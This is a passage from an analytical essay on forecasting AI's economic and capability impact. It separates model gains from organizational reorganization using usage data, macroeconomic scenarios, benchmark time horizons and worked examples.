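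The usage data also come from people who chose what to ask. Anthropic points out that if they avoid tasks on which they expect Claude to fail, its success rate will look better than it would on all tasks. These people may also have rearranged their work to suit the model, so applying their gains to others who are less prepared makes the estimate too high. The data could also lead to an estimate that is too low, because they come from November 2025 and older models and miss anything that happens outside a session. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) acknowledges that it lacks data from outside sessions and introduces a survey of users to help fill the gap.

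Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, repeated the 1.8-point figure in a discussion at Harvard in September 2026. 赵 reports in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* that McCrory also said firms would need to make other investments to get the gains, and that AI may have little effect at a large company until the company reorganizes its data. The figure is therefore better read as what AI could add if firms make those investments.

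### Newer scenarios and the statistics so far

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), separates more of the inputs. It multiplies the share of tasks within AI's reach, the share of that work for which people use AI, and the gain from each use. The table gives the paper's inputs for 2026 and its three scenarios for 2030. The productivity figure for 2026 is a rough calculation from the paper's formula.

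| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks within AI's reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when AI is used | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Gain in total factor productivity | 0.25–0.4% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

Separating reach from use is an improvement. As Anton Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. But the model's estimate of the gain from each use still rests on trials and results from leading firms, and it doesn't change as AI spreads. The actual gain might fall as AI reaches less prepared firms, or rise as firms reorganize. Korinek and colleagues suggest that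 a future version might let firms differ in their capacity to adopt AI. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

Because the model multiplies these inputs, national productivity figures can't show which of them is low, and for now they can show very little about AI's effect. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman guesses that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. The model's inputs for 2026 imply a gain of about that size, which would be easy to miss in the national figures.

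Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so economic statistics that show little effect from AI so far are weak evidence, and equally weak, for either a small eventual effect or a coming boom.

Many forecasters already distinguish AI's capability from its impact. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, yet expected GDP to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with a typical official or private forecast of 2.0%. These respondents may have allowed for slow reorganization, or they may have underestimated how much the economy will change once reorganization happens, and we can't tell which from a single growth figure.

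### Timelines and benchmarks

Forecasts of AI capability can depend even more heavily on attribution. After Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive, Ryan Greenblatt described in a Redwood Research post how his forecasts would change if the figure were real. His median for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all of an AI company's programming, would move from 4 years away to about 1.3, or from 2030 to the summer of 2027, counting from April 2026. His median for AI matching people at AI research as a whole would move from 5 years away to 2.5.

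Greenblatt explains in a footnote that the date moves mainly because he would conclude that current models were more capable than he had thought, and so closer to automating the work. Only a small part of the shift comes from faster staff building better models sooner.

This makes the forecast sensitive to everything else that affects staff productivity. Suppose the fourfold gain were real, but a factor of 2 came from better internal tools and a new division of work between people and agents. The models would then be less advanced than a fourfold gain suggests. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 could instead understate how advanced the models are if staff hadn't yet learned to use the new model well. He considers the disagreement about uplift unusually tractable because he would shorten his timelines if uplift proved high, and he expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if it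 proved low.

Benchmarks avoid part of the problem because they measure a model's performance outside any organization. A popular measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Forecasters can extrapolate it without knowing how any company is organized.

A model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on how people set up the work. In Anthropic's usage data from November 2025, Claude's horizon was about 3.5 hours when software sent it a single request. In conversations, where people could correct it along the way, a straight-line extrapolation put the horizon at about 19 hours. METR's benchmark gave about 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models of that period. People chose different tasks for each setting, so the difference isn't purely due to the back-and-forth, but it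 is a reason not to treat any one horizon as a property of the model.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Most of the tasks behind METR's original measure took people 8 hours or less, and METR reports that by early 2026 the strongest models had nearly saturated even an expanded set. METR has also studied how much the choice of scaffold changes the result. If a developer improves the scaffold and the model at the same time, the benchmark trend includes a one-time gain from the scaffold, like the gain a firm gets from reorganizing.

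The dispute over Mythos Preview shows how much this can matter. Anthropic's capability index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and the slope ratios it published in April implied a new pace of 29 to 67 points a year. Someone who thought the jump came from a single discovery or an unusually large model would instead have predicted a return to 15. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored about one point above the old trend, compared with nearly six for Mythos Preview. This result, which some people took as a sign that the jump was a one-off, was weak evidence because Opus 4.7 wasn't meant to be Anthropic's most capable model and Mythos Preview had had little time to help build it.

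METR's October estimate puts the pace at 1.9 times the old one, which favors a lasting acceleration near the bottom of the April range. Forecasts that extended the steepest line would have been far too high, and forecasts that dismissed the jump would have been too low. The benchmark measured the jump well enough, but forecasters needed to know its cause to predict what came next.

### When capability outruns the organization

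A model can also produce more output than people can act on. Suppose an AI model finds 5,000 security flaws in widely used software and reports them to the maintainers. By the end of the year, the maintainers have marked 200 of them, or 4%, as fixed.

A flaw that AI discovers stays open until someone checks the report, writes a repair and gets users to install it. A near-term forecast based only on fixes would therefore understate AI's contribution to security, while one based only on discoveries would overstate how much safer software will become. The count of fixes could also overstate the delay if some reports are recent or maintainers have fixed flaws without marking them.

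A large software company with its own security staff and a regular system for distributing fixes might repair most of the security flaws AI finds in its software within weeks. That would be evidence of what AI can do in an organization built to handle its output, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how quickly two volunteers will repair a free software library.

A similar backlog could build up in science. Suppose a laboratory's researchers think of 10 hypotheses a month and can test 8. AI doubles the hypotheses to 20, but the researchers still test 8, so measured output doesn't change. If the laboratory later buys equipment that lets them test 20, output rises 2.5-fold with no change in the AI. A forecaster who tracked only results would have seen no effect from AI and then a sudden jump. The growing backlog would have been an early sign of the jump, although many of the extra hypotheses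 might not be worth testing.

### A procedure for forecasters

Forecasters can reduce errors in attributing gains to AI or organizational change by recording models and organizations separately. For models, they need results over time on the same tasks with the same scaffold, with older models rerun each time. For organizations, useful records include how much work goes through new procedures, who has been trained, which data the AI can access and how long finished work waits for review. When output jumps, forecasters can check whether the model results or the organizational records changed. If both changed in the same month, it may not be possible to tell yet which caused the jump.

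The next step is to use a range of values for the interaction between AI and reform. In the hospital example, suppose every hospital adopts the AI but only some also reform. AI alone raises output by 10%, and reform alone would raise it by 15%. If the two don't interact, hospitals that do both gain 25%. They gain 60% with the interaction assumed earlier, and they might gain 100% with a stronger one. The table shows the average gain across all hospitals.

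| Share of hospitals that reform | No interaction | Interaction as in the example | Stronger interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5% | 15% | 19% |
| 30% | 14.5% | 25% | 37% |
| 50% | 17.5% | 35% | 55% |

When few hospitals have reformed, the size of the interaction hardly affects the average. As more of them reform, it becomes the main source of uncertainty, so a ten-year forecast should have a much wider range than a forecast for next year. A forecaster without evidence on the interaction should publish the whole row rather than pick the middle column.

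Finally, forecasters should make dated predictions that are more likely to come true under one explanation than under another. For the firm that gained 60%, suppose a forecaster thinks the model and the reorganization are equally likely to have been the main cause. The firm plans to upgrade its model in early 2027 and keep its procedures the same. She gives an 80% chance that output will rise by less than 20% by the end of June if the reorganization was the main cause of the earlier gain, and a 10% chance if the model was. If output then rises by 12%, she should raise her probability that the reorganization was the main cause from 50% to about 89%.

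Counts of reported and repaired security flaws would allow a similar test. If maintainers are the bottleneck, a better model released in early 2027 should add many more reports than repairs by the end of June, except at projects that also hire people or automate their checks. If repairs rise as fast as reports at projects that made neither change, then probably either the bottleneck was elsewhere or the new model is good enough to write repairs that maintainers can accept with little checking.

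Such a test will take longer for the whole economy. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios mostly diverge after 2027, so a forecaster who expects the substantial scenario should say now what productivity figure for 2028 or 2029 would change her mind. Until then, she could learn more by comparing firms that have had the same models since 2026 but differ in how much they have reorganized.
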